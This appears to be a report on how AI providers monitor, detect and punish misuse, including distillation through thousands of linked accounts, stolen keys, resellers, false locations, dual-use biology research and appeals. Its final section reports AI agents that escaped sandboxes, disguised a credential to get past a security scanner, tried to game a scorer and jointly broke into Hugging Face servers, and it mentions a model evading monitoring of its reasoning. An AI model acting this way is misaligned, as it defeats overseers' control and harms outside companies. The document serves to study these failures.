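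The number of techniques a user employs is a weak signal of both skill and risk. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) says the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. A state-sponsored group with the maximum risk score of 100 used 30, about as many as some medium-risk accounts. The group stood out because its software let Claude carry out successive stages of an attack with little human input.

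Lateral movement, going from one compromised machine to others in the same network, was a better signal. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Part of that gap may come from the scoring method, which weights lateral movement heavily. Authorised penetration testers also move laterally, so this signal would produce many false alarms in their tier.

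Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase in risk. To see how large this effect could be, suppose 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk misusers are active in each half of the year. In the first half, the provider catches 400 of the low-risk group and 200 of the higher-risk group, so 33% of the banned accounts are higher-risk. In the second half, it again catches 400 low-risk misusers, but a better monitor catches 510 higher-risk ones. The higher-risk share of banned accounts rises to 56%, although the misusers themselves haven't changed. The shift in techniques is some evidence of a real change, but the monitor could also have improved at detecting those techniques.

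Banned accounts can't show the miss rate, because the data excludes every misuser that Anthropic failed to detect. The 832 accounts could have come from a population of 1,000 misusers or 100,000. Anthropic has also used the study to update its classifiers, which is reasonable but may lead future monitors to find more accounts like the ones they already catch.

To estimate the miss rate, a provider has to examine accounts that it didn't flag. In the base-rate example, 2 operators in breach remain among 9,882 unflagged ones, so a careful review of 1,000 chosen at random would have only about a 20% chance of finding either. It takes less work to have testers imitate misuse and count how often the monitor detects it. This measures the catch rate for methods the testers know, which may be quite different from the rate for real attackers.

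### Biology research with an unclear purpose

Detection is even harder when the same work could lead to a medicine or a weapon. For its September report, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science that apparently raised no particular concern, even though the company had selected this group for its risk. Some had notable dual-use potential, but Anthropic doesn't say how many.

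The report describes five cases in more detail. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work involving potentially dangerous changes to the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain. The applicants seemed to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. This combination prompted an investigation, which uncovered a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude.

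Another researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan work on bird flu. Anthropic's classifiers confined this work to its weakest models, and the company judged that those models had given mainly clerical help. In a third case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. They blocked little of the work in the last two cases, which involved venoms and toxins. Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, while these researchers were designing new compounds with possible medical uses.

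Anthropic banned the accounts but does not claim that the scientists intended harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reported that uncertainty about their aims was one reason the company withheld their names. Anthropic could ban them anyway because they had gotten around its regional restrictions, which is a hard violation. Proving this required account and network records but no judgment about the purpose of the toxin research.

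This makes the bans easier to defend, but it doesn't show that the monitoring identified dangerous research. Everyone who uses Claude from a blocked region has to get around the restriction, whether they study toxins or translate novels. Among these users, a hidden location therefore leaves the odds of a harmful purpose almost unchanged. One researcher's instruction to keep the identity of the toxins vague in progress reports is more suspicious, although scientists also hide details from competitors. The regional rule wouldn't help catch somebody doing the same work in a permitted country.

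Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users, because a classifier can't reliably identify intent in such technical work. The cases support the point about classifiers but are weaker evidence that vetting would solve the problem, since the bird flu researcher worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context and might have passed an identity check. Outsiders also have to rely on Anthropic's interpretation of the cases, because Anthropic withholds the institutions' names and most of the scientific details from its report.

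### The privacy cost of keeping evidence

Judging the purpose of an activity usually requires seeing the content of conversations. The platform in the chikungunya case used a service with zero data retention, which Anthropic says hid that content. The case is a strong argument for the data retention that Anthropic requires in its security tiers.

Monitoring can also expose people who never agreed to it. While investigating Chinese AI companies for distillation, Anthropic found that some had silently forwarded their customers' conversations to Claude. The conversations contained names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people, and one set included live credentials for a Russian government database. Many of these customers probably did not know that Anthropic could see their data.

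In the hospital test, the retained results might include patients' names, working passwords and the hospital's weak points. Governments may also seek retained data, and Anthropic says the legal requests it processes can cover the content of conversations.

False alarms increase the loss of privacy. In the base-rate example, if investigators read the records of every firm the first monitor flagged, they would read those of 100 honest firms. A second, independent automated check would reduce that number to five, so it can protect privacy as well as save time.

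Surapani and colleagues discuss redacting sensitive fields, encrypting some of them and limiting the purposes for which people may read the log. But redacting the wrong field can make a rule impossible to check. Sometimes the firm can replace the field with a substitute. For example, the log could contain a code calculated from each password with a secret key. Investigators could then confirm that the agent had used the payroll password it found on the hospital's server, but somebody who stole only the log couldn't read the password.

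Proving a hard violation generally requires less private information than proving an inferred one. Addresses, times, tool names and permission changes are enough to prove that the agent contacted the payroll company, and they reveal little about patients. The firm could keep those records for a year and delete prompts and results after 30 days unless somebody had opened an investigation. If the payroll company took two months to notice the login, the firm could still prove the login happened but might no longer have the prompts showing whether a tester had ordered it.

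## How monitoring is evaded, and what narrows the gaps

A provider can keep complete records of an account and still be wrong about who is using it, where they are or what they want. People who expect to be monitored try to exploit such mistakes. The best-documented cases involve distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

### When many accounts are one actor

Many monitors score each account separately, as if it belonged to a separate actor. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or only about 670 exchanges per account on average. According to Anthropic, the companies used proxy services, which resell access and spread their customers' requests over many accounts. One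 proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. New accounts replaced the ones that Anthropic banned.

In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign (reported in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*). Anthropic's September report attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. The table uses Anthropic's figures to estimate how busy the accounts were.

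| Accused company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | About 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | One day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | Up to about 860 |
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | Ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |

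Accounts that lasted only a few days would have been busier than these averages suggest. Even so, a daily limit on each account would have done little to reduce the Moonshot traffic. The Alibaba peak is high for a person typing questions but ordinary for an agent.

Outsiders can't check these accusations, because Anthropic hasn't published the network and account data behind them. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies and has asked Congress to penalise them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that three US agencies made similar accusations against six companies in September, and that none of the six responded to requests for comment. Alibaba had not responded to the June accusation when the Chinese newspaper Global Times published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026).

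Moonshot denied in July that it had distilled Claude to build Kimi K3, according to UDN's *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude 月之暗面：性能源自三大自研技術*. The denial predates Anthropic's September report, so it doesn't address the 5,380 accounts. The introduction to CSET's translated statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, says that China's commerce ministry rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. NDTV Profit's *China Probes AI Startups DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Claude Data Routing, Breaches* relays a report by The Information that China has since opened investigations into DeepSeek and Moonshot over the alleged routing of sensitive user queries to Claude. Even if Anthropic has blamed the wrong companies, its account counts suggest that someone was running thousands of accounts together.

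The main countermeasure is to review linked accounts as a group. In the February case, Anthropic saw accounts with shared payment methods, identical usage patterns and coordinated timing. It now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them, instead of banning them one at a time.

Honest users can look linked too. The penetration-testing firm's thirty employees share an office network and a company card, and may run the same tools at the same hour. A provider that acted on those links alone could suspend the whole firm because of one suspicious tester. It should treat a link as a reason to investigate and look for separate evidence against each account. Linked-account review also works less well when the accounts have little in common. Moonshot used several types of account, which Anthropic says made the campaign harder to recognise as coordinated. After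 Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

### When the account holder isn't the user

A stolen key makes a thief's requests look like an honest customer's. Anthropic's September report describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. They stole one target's AI API keys from that target's software vendors. An attacker then used one of the keys for about three weeks, compromised a French retail chain and probed another company's systems.

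If the key had expired after seven days, as Anthropic requires in its Defense Access tier, the thief would have lost about two of those three weeks. But a thief who still had access to the software vendor might also have stolen the replacement. Short-lived keys also create work for honest customers, who must automate key replacement or risk a long scan stopping halfway.

Hardware-bound sign-in makes stealing an account harder because a password is no longer enough. Okta, which sells sign-in products, recommends that AI providers require passkeys tied to a device when people create accounts. Okta says it has not seen passkeys in any of the sign-up fraud campaigns it tracks. This is modest evidence, since fraudsters have little reason to bother with passkeys while other services accept passwords. Users need a suitable device and a way to regain access if they lose it. A passkey protects a person's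 login, but an agent that runs overnight still needs a credential of its own, which a thief could copy.

None of this stops an account holder who wants to share access. Okta found grey-market services that sell access to AI models at discounts of 70% to 90%. One service, Poison Claude, said it collected accounts with free introductory credit and sent each customer's request through one of those accounts. A configuration mistake revealed that it had 881 users, 872 of them active. The provider would see a valid account and might never learn the buyer's name.

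Many buyers probably want a lower price or live where the provider doesn't sell, so buying through a reseller is weak evidence that someone plans to cause harm. Buyers also take a risk, because the reseller can read and sell their prompts. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, trained on conversations bought from such resellers.

Providers can ask for proof of identity when an account shows signs of resale. According to Okta, Anthropic said in April that it would check some new accounts using a government document and a live selfie. These checks take honest users' time, reduce their privacy, and exclude people without suitable documents. A verified person can also still rent out the account. For elevated tiers, a provider could repeat the check at unexpected times and compare the work with what the operator described in its application. That might expose a reseller that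 applied to do penetration testing but whose customers also used the account for homework and translating novels. It would not expose a reseller whose only customer was another testing firm.

### When the location is false

A network address identifies the last computer that passed on a request, which may be far from the person who wrote it. Most of the accounts that Anthropic linked to Moonshot appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. The US agencies' advisory also described intermediaries that strip identifying data from requests, The Next Web reported. Company registration can be misleading too. Anthropic alleges that MiniMax sold access to American models through a shell company with no obvious links to its parent. That arrangement would also hide MiniMax from a rule based on ownership.

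A provider can compare the network address with payment details, identity documents and the hours when the account is active. Each comparison wrongly flags some honest users. For example, a tester working in Tokyo may pay with a British card and connect through their firm's private network. Some proxy traffic passes through ordinary home connections, and Okta warns that blocking these connections is risky because they often have little or no history of abuse. Okta also reports that Anthropic built a system to detect account abuse in Asian time zones but said it would remove the system. Time zones are a crude signal because they can't distinguish users in Singapore, where Anthropic sells its services, from users in Shanghai, where it doesn't.

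Operators with elevated access can reasonably accept tighter rules. OpenAI already requires GPT‑6 Cyber customers to connect from a fixed list of network addresses. This is easy for a firm with one office, although a travelling tester would have to connect through that office. An intruder on the office's network would still pass the check, as would a customer who relays other people's requests through it.

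### When no single request looks harmful

A single distillation request can look ordinary, such as one for a careful data analysis with the reasoning written out. Anthropic says the pattern becomes clear when variations of the same request arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, points out that every method it lists also has harmless uses. For example, a university researcher might send a model 10,000 similar questions to measure its errors, and a company might use one model to grade another's answers.

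Fraud can be just as hard to recognise from a single conversation. Anthropic reported that a Chinese app studio used Claude to run over 4,700 invented personalities on dating apps it advertised as fully human. In two weeks in April 2026, these personalities talked to at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-playing or companion app, so no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money. The studio also used other companies' models to create profile images and suggest replies to its human workers, so even a complete history of its Claude accounts would have left out part of the operation.

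A retained history can reveal such patterns, but here the provider would also have needed to see the studio's advertisements, because a companion app that told users they were talking to a machine could produce a similar history.

The US agencies also suggested secretly making subtle changes to the answers given to users suspected of distillation. This could spoil the stolen training data without alerting the company collecting it. But The Next Web objected that an ordinary customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way to know. In the hospital test, a weakened agent might miss a serious flaw and report that the patient portal was safe. If the agent refused instead, the firm would at least know to check by hand. Providers should therefore not secretly weaken answers for accounts approved for security work, even if they do so for anonymous accounts that show strong evidence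 of distillation.

### What the monitor never sees

Some activity leaves the provider with little to examine, such as the conversations in the chikungunya case that were unavailable because of zero data retention. Mandatory retention closes that gap, but it is a drawback for customers with confidential data.

An agent's written reasoning can also be incomplete. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT‑6 Astra could sometimes evade monitoring of its written reasoning in tests that pushed it to do so. This monitoring therefore cannot be the only evidence that an agent stayed within its limits.

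The largest blind spot is what a user does after leaving. Z.AI (also called Zhipu) allegedly tried to harvest cybersecurity answers from Anthropic's Fable model and gave up when its safeguards interfered. Anthropic says the company's employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model because they judged the safeguards there weaker. This is displacement, in which a restriction moves an activity elsewhere instead of ending it. Anthropic could observe part of the move only because one of the new targets was also an Anthropic model.

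In a hypothetical case, a provider tightens its rules and the harmful attempts it detects fall from 100 a month to 20. Of the 80 it no longer detects, 50 have moved to another provider, 15 to open-weight models, and 5 to stolen accounts that the monitor classifies as legitimate. The other 10 have stopped. Total harmful attempts have therefore fallen by only 10%, although the provider's records show an 80% drop.

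Displacement can still reduce harm if the alternative is less capable, slower or more expensive. The benefit is smaller if a rival's model is just as good, and it may not last if open-weight models catch up. Distillation could help them catch up faster. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a copied model can gain the original's abilities without its safety measures, and anyone could run it privately if its maker released it. Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the harvested answers contain little about those subjects. If so, a monitor that looks only for dangerous topics would miss much of the relevant traffic.

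Providers can detect some of the misuse that moves from one service to another by sharing warnings. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation attempts that break their terms, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Music Business Worldwide. Anthropic also gave its findings on the dating apps to the companies whose models the studio had used. But Anthropic argues that US antitrust rules, which limit cooperation between competitors, make such sharing harder.

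Shared warnings can also spread mistakes. If Anthropic wrongly flagged the penetration testers and OpenAI suspended them on that basis alone, the firm could lose both models in an afternoon, and an appeal to one company might not persuade the other. Providers could limit the damage by sharing specific evidence, such as a stolen card number or the address of an attack server, and letting each company decide for itself. Warnings should also expire, and the issuer should send a correction if one turns out to be wrong. Even a well-run exchange covers only its members. If an attacker runs an open-weight model on a private computer, no provider can issue a warning, and the hospital has to detect the attack from its own records.

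## Responding to an operator's breach: demotion, removal, appeal and return

When a provider finds evidence of a breach, it has to decide how much access to take away before it knows exactly what happened. If it waits for proof, an attacker may have another night of access to the payroll company's systems, but a hasty ban may cut off an honest firm. The table lists proposed grounds for each of six responses.

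| Response | What the operator loses | Evidence that justifies it | How quickly to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one request | One answer | A classifier's score | Before the answer arrives |
| Send the request to a weaker model | Some quality on that request | A doubtful score, if a weaker model's answer would be safe | At once, with a notice to the user |
| Restrict the account | Speed or some permissions, for a limited time | Repeated flags or a minor hard violation | Within hours, followed by human review |
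| Suspend the tier | Elevated access, but not the ordinary service | A serious hard violation, or credible signs of a stolen account or continuing harm | Within minutes if harm is continuing, with human review within a day |
| Remove the operator | The account or its place in the programme | Reviewed evidence of deliberate misuse, a forged application or repeated breaches | After the operator has had a chance to reply |
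| Report to the authorities | Privacy, and possibly someone's liberty | Evidence of a serious crime or danger to a person, or a legal duty to report | At once if someone is in danger |

Urgency lowers the amount of evidence a provider needs for a temporary step. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged operator is really in breach, *H* the harm that a day's suspension would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of that suspension if it isn't. Suspending is worthwhile when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

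*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If a day's suspension would cost an honest firm $5,000 and a real attack would do $95,000 of damage, the provider should suspend the firm whenever *p*, the probability that the attack is real, is above 5%. If the attack would do only $5,000 of damage, the threshold is 50%.

Removing a firm needs much stronger evidence than suspending it, even when the attack could do serious harm. The suspension has already stopped the attack, so removing the firm immediately prevents little further harm, and the firm could lose months of business if the removal is a mistake.

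A provider can skip or combine these responses. If a thief is using the firm's login, the provider should go straight to suspension, because a warning email or a weaker model gives the thief more time. If an operator is using an agent to extort a hospital, the provider may need to suspend, remove and report the operator on the same day. A large number of flags is a poor reason to skip steps, because honest penetration testers set off many false alarms.

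Reporting is easiest to justify when the evidence needs little interpretation. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic (2026) sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation, and 12,614 of them came from matching files against known abuse material. A login to the payroll company is harder to judge, because it may be legal if the company agreed to it. The provider should normally contact the company first, because the company can say whether it gave permission and decide whether to call the police.

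### OpenAI's rules in February and since

In February 2026, OpenAI's main response to suspicious requests in Codex, its coding agent, was to send them to a weaker model. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors rerouted high-risk traffic from GPT‑5.3‑Codex to GPT‑5.2. Users could regain the newer model by joining Trusted Access, which for individuals meant proving their identity.

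Letting developers regain access by submitting an identity document was convenient for honest ones, but it didn't establish whether the flag was correct. A criminal with a genuine passport could regain access too, while an innocent developer who didn't want to submit a document could only report the mistake and wait. OpenAI acknowledged that Trusted Access wouldn't suit everyone, and planned to check individual requests instead of whole accounts in most cases.

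By June it had done this only in part. For GPT‑5.6, OpenAI introduced an extra check that delays a risky-looking answer, then releases or withholds it. Users who don't want to wait can retry with GPT‑5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model, and OpenAI says the check won't switch them to another model without telling them. But if an account sends many risky-looking requests, the check may apply to everything it sends to GPT‑5.6 Sol or Terra, including requests unrelated to security or biology.

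These account-level checks are temporary, but new risky-looking activity extends them and OpenAI gives no maximum length, so a penetration tester without Daybreak approval could face them for an entire job. OpenAI says that a notice about the checks doesn't by itself mean the user broke its rules. In November, OpenAI still listed rerouting to a fallback model among the safety messages that Daybreak customers might see.

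The API, through which companies connect their own software to a model, has a harsher rule. A user in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quoted the February version, under which OpenAI could temporarily revoke access to the model once suspicious activity passed a threshold. The current rule is similar and applies to models that OpenAI rates High or Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI refers to a seven-day period, which would be half of a two-week contract, and tells customers to contact support if they need a mistaken restriction lifted sooner.

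A customer can limit the damage by labelling each end user's requests with a separate identifier. OpenAI promises human review and warnings before it revokes an identified user's access, but not before it cuts off an organisation that doesn't use identifiers. The testing firm should give each employee an identifier and attach it to every agent that employee starts.

The firm assigns these identifiers, so the provider can rely on them only as far as it trusts the firm. A dishonest firm could give a suspended employee a new identifier, and a thief who stole the firm's key could make up as many as needed. If the firm may be involved, or someone else may have its key, the provider should suspend the whole account.

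OpenAI also blocks individual requests from API customers with zero data retention. The error can arrive while the model is still sending its answer, so the customer's runtime should discard any incomplete tool call.

### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access to its security tiers at its sole discretion. Its Cyber Verification Program also requires by default that people be able to review automated safety flags. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, doesn't yet support such review, so Anthropic limits the programme there to organisations with a data retention exemption.

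The programme's seven-day wait before reapplying applies to applicants Anthropic has rejected. Anthropic doesn't say whether an operator that has lost access can reapply the same way, or what it would have to prove. A week may be long enough to find a missing client reference, but it is short for repairing the controls that allowed a breach. The ordinary application is also a poor test of repair because it mostly covers identity, skill and security arrangements, and the operator met those requirements before the breach.

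There is more public data on Anthropic's bans, which cover all its services. The table combines figures Anthropic (2026) published in January with newer ones from July. The percentages are approximate because some appeals may concern bans from an earlier period.

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
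| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned bans as a share of all bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Very different rates of wrongful bans could have produced the low reversal rate of 3.3% for late 2025. Anthropic might have wrongly banned 2,000 accounts. If 1,700 of their owners appealed and reviewers recognised every mistake, there would be 1,700 reversals. Or it might have wrongly banned 145,000 accounts, a tenth of all those it banned. If 17,000 of their owners appealed and reviewers recognised one mistake in ten, there would also be 1,700 reversals. In both cases, the other appeals could have come from people who were correctly banned. The second case is deliberately extreme, but the published figures don't rule it out.

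The rise to 10.6% is just as hard to interpret, because Anthropic may have made more mistakes in 2026 or its reviewers may have become better at finding them. A low reversal rate doesn't necessarily mean a provider makes few mistakes, since a provider that rejected every appeal would have a rate of zero.

To estimate the error rate, a provider could review a random sample of bans, including ones that nobody appealed. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 100 mistakes in the extreme case and one or two in the other. Without new evidence, such as an explanation from the account holder, the reviewers might repeat the original errors. The sample also wouldn't cover wrongful demotions, in which the user keeps the account but loses a model or tier.

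### Users demoted by mistake

On the afternoon of 12 February 2026, a paying Codex user noticed that the model had become much slower and felt different. They turned on detailed logs and found that GPT‑5.2 was answering instead of GPT‑5.3‑Codex, according to their *Ask HN* post (2026). The cause was reportedly a bug that mistakenly flagged some users for cyber abuse.

OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* had warned that the monitors might affect developers and security professionals while the company calibrated them. But at first, only the newest test version of Codex's command-line tool notified users when they were rerouted. People can't appeal a demotion they don't know about, and this user learned of theirs only by reading a technical log.

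OpenAI reportedly fixed the bug, and affected users didn't need to do anything. Identity verification, the usual way to reverse a demotion, may have been less dependable, because a later comment in the same thread seems to describe a verified user being rerouted again. OpenAI had expected its safeguards to affect a very small portion of traffic, but we can't infer from that how many people the bug demoted.

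The August case began with an error in OpenAI's verification. Around 19 August, individual users of Daybreak Blue lost access because OpenAI had removed the affected accounts. OpenAI apologised and emailed users a link to verify again. In the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, it described those affected only as a "limited set". Several users complained that they had lost access before receiving any notice.

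Some users also reported that when they reapplied, the identity check succeeded but the application still failed, and that after three attempts they couldn't start another. One user, who had held access for more than a month, wrote that support confirmed the technical fault and recommended reapplying, but then said it couldn't change the rejection that followed. These accounts are unverified, and people who regained access easily had less reason to post, so the thread can't show how often reapplication failed.

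OpenAI's written instructions were also inconsistent. On 20 August, OpenAI told affected users on a help page to reapply, but the same page said verification didn't support retries or appeals. By November, users could try again if the verification screen offered another attempt, but support still couldn't override a decision or explain the checks behind it.

If the fault had let in people who should have failed, OpenAI had good reason to check them again. But it could have given users two weeks to verify before removing them, except where an account's activity looked dangerous. It also assessed the new applications under its current requirements and didn't guarantee approval, so an honest user could lose access because of OpenAI's mistake and then be rejected under requirements that didn't exist when they joined.

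Other mistakes have affected ordinary accounts. IsDown's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) records that OpenAI wrongly suspended some accounts in June and then had to restore logins and fix problems with subscriptions and credits. In another incident, OpenAI found that its abuse and fraud systems had wrongly limited some accounts' use of Codex.

Users also need to know what they are accused of before they can appeal. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a developer complained that OpenAI's warning didn't give enough information to identify the activity behind it. The developer asked which request had caused the warning, which policy that request had supposedly violated, and whether a manual review could remove the warning.

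A provider can give the time, account, target and rule for a flag without revealing how its classifier works. An honest firm could use those details to find the session in its own records, while an attacker would learn little beyond what they had just done. A more detailed explanation could help an attacker avoid the next flag, so the provider has some reason to withhold it.

### A way back for the testing firm

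The following procedure is a proposal. In this example, one of the firm's testers tells the agent to try logging in to the payroll company's systems, which the contract excludes. The payroll company traces the attempt and complains to the provider the next morning.

The provider immediately suspends the tester's access and every agent, session and key that depends on it, though the suspension may take some time to reach every server. It also pauses the hospital project and asks the firm to preserve its logs. The firm's other projects can continue if the records clearly connect the attempt to this tester. If all thirty employees share a key, the provider can't tell who else was involved, so it has to suspend the whole firm's access to the offensive tier. In either case, the firm keeps its access to the defensive tier and can use it to analyse the logs.

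Within one working day, a person at the provider reviews the evidence and tells the firm the time of the suspected breach, the account and target involved, and the rule at issue. The firm then has three working days to reply. If the firm shows that someone stole the tester's login or that the agent chose the target without instructions, the provider closes the misuse case and deals with the actual cause.

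Otherwise, the penalty depends on who knew about the test. If the tester mistyped an address and reported it, the provider can lift the suspension once the firm corrects its target list. If the tester deliberately chose the payroll company without the firm's knowledge, the tester loses elevated access for a year and the firm goes on probation after making repairs. If a manager ordered the test or someone deleted the logs, the provider removes the firm.

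Probation is justified, though it may seem unfair to the other 29 employees, because the firm's runtime should have refused the login whoever asked for it. The same weakness could let another employee do the same thing, so the firm should have to prove that it has repaired the weakness, not just promise to be careful.

The provider can set up a harmless machine outside the target list and check that the runtime refuses to connect to it. This is a better test than a training certificate, which would be weak proof. The firm also shows that testers can't edit the target list themselves, that each employee has a separate identifier, and that the suspended tester's old credentials no longer work. It gives the payroll company a written account of what the agent reached, and it deletes any data the agent took when investigators no longer need it.

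The firm then enters a probationary version of the offensive tier.

| Part of the tier | Rule during probation |
|---|---|
| Targets | The client confirms every target directly with the provider |
| Team | Five named testers, each with a separate identifier |
| Running time | No unattended runs |
| Credentials | All keys expire daily |
| Approval | A second tester approves the first exploit against each system |
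| Log check | The firm compares its log with the client's server log every week |
| Provider review | A person reads every refused call to an unlisted target and a random quarter of sessions |
| Length | At least 60 days and 20 test sessions, with a decision by day 120 |

The minimum number of sessions prevents the firm from finishing probation by doing no work. But 20 clean sessions are only modest evidence, because a firm that broke the rules in one session out of ten would have about a 12% chance of completing 20 without a breach (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). The firm's testers may also be more careful while they know someone is watching.

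The provider should therefore test the controls as well as count breaches. On two unannounced dates, its staff submit a call to an unlisted machine that the provider owns. The firm returns to the full tier if its runtime blocks both calls, its logs match the client's, and no employee has directed another test outside the contract. If the firm hasn't completed 20 sessions by day 120, it can have one extension or move to the defensive tier.

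The firm would be removed for a second deliberate attack on an unauthorised target, for altering the logs, or for lending its access to someone else. A failed control test would return it to the repair stage. A person would have to confirm a breach before an automated flag could extend the firm's probation or end its access.

The firm could appeal at any stage to someone who had taken no part in the first decision and had the power to restore access. The firm would get an answer within five working days. If the provider was wrong, it would restore the tier and any lost credit, clear the firm's record, and correct any warning it had sent to other providers.

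OpenAI can already suspend one identified user, and a customer can ask support to end an API restriction early. Anthropic can narrow access instead of withdrawing it, and its separate workspaces make it easier to pause one project. But the published rules for Daybreak and the Cyber Verification Program don't set penalties according to who knew about a breach. They also include no probationary tier with tests for leaving it and no deadline for deciding appeals.

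OpenAI comes closest to requiring proof of repair when an individual loses Daybreak access because of a security lapse, such as having no qualifying hardware key. The user corrects the setting, verifies their identity again and reapplies, but approval isn't guaranteed. Software can easily check whether an account has a hardware key, but if a firm's tester attacked the wrong company, someone at the provider would have to examine the firm's fix.

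## When the agent itself exceeded its permissions

Suppose the provider's review finds that the testing firm's agent logged in to the payroll system unprompted. Suspending the firm would stop that agent, but other customers would still be running the same model.

The provider has to restrict whatever produced the action, which could be the model version, its tools, the environment it runs in or the people authorised to run it. In this case the provider could withdraw the version from exploit work for every customer, and the firm could remove the agent's general web tool, close the network route to the payroll company and let only named staff start a run. In the first hours nobody knows which of these matters most, so the provider and the firm may need to restrict all four and loosen each restriction separately later.

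In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had to impose restrictions like these on their own work. The agents were running in the companies' research and safety tests, so there was no customer to punish.

### OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, but this one often kept looking for a way out.

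In one test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for submissions on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions and, after spending an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox, published its method on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

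In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised a credential so that the scanner wouldn't recognise it. It described this as a way around the scanner in both its reasoning and its comments to the user. Every step of such a plan could pass a check applied to each tool call separately.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built new tests from these failures. It had found that its models retained instructions less well during long jobs, so it trained this model to retain them better. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user decides whether to continue.

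OpenAI then replayed a small set of jobs in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. One of the missed actions was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop on a machine, which did no damage only because it timed out. On a hospital server, the same command could have shut down the patient portal. OpenAI gives no counts, and the model doesn't always take the same action when a job is replayed, so chance could explain some of the improvement.

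OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. The weak point is that the user who can dismiss an alert also wants the job finished, so someone else should decide whether to dismiss serious alerts.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

On the day OpenAI published that account, its security staff found evidence that its agents had broken into the model host Hugging Face. An unreleased research model trained for persistence did most of the damage, with some involvement from GPT‑5.6 Sol. OpenAI does not say in either account whether the research model was the long-horizon model.

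According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox, where it was allowed to run programs and install software from an internal package server but had no direct internet access. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

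The shared package server undermined this isolation because agents could leave messages for each other there and use flaws in the server to reach the internet. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, despite recognising that it was outside their task. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

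Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI describes the attack as a search for solutions, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours they had found a way to produce the correct answers, but they expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of agents attacked another company to get around this check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built it.

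| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed, and what they did |
|---|---|---|
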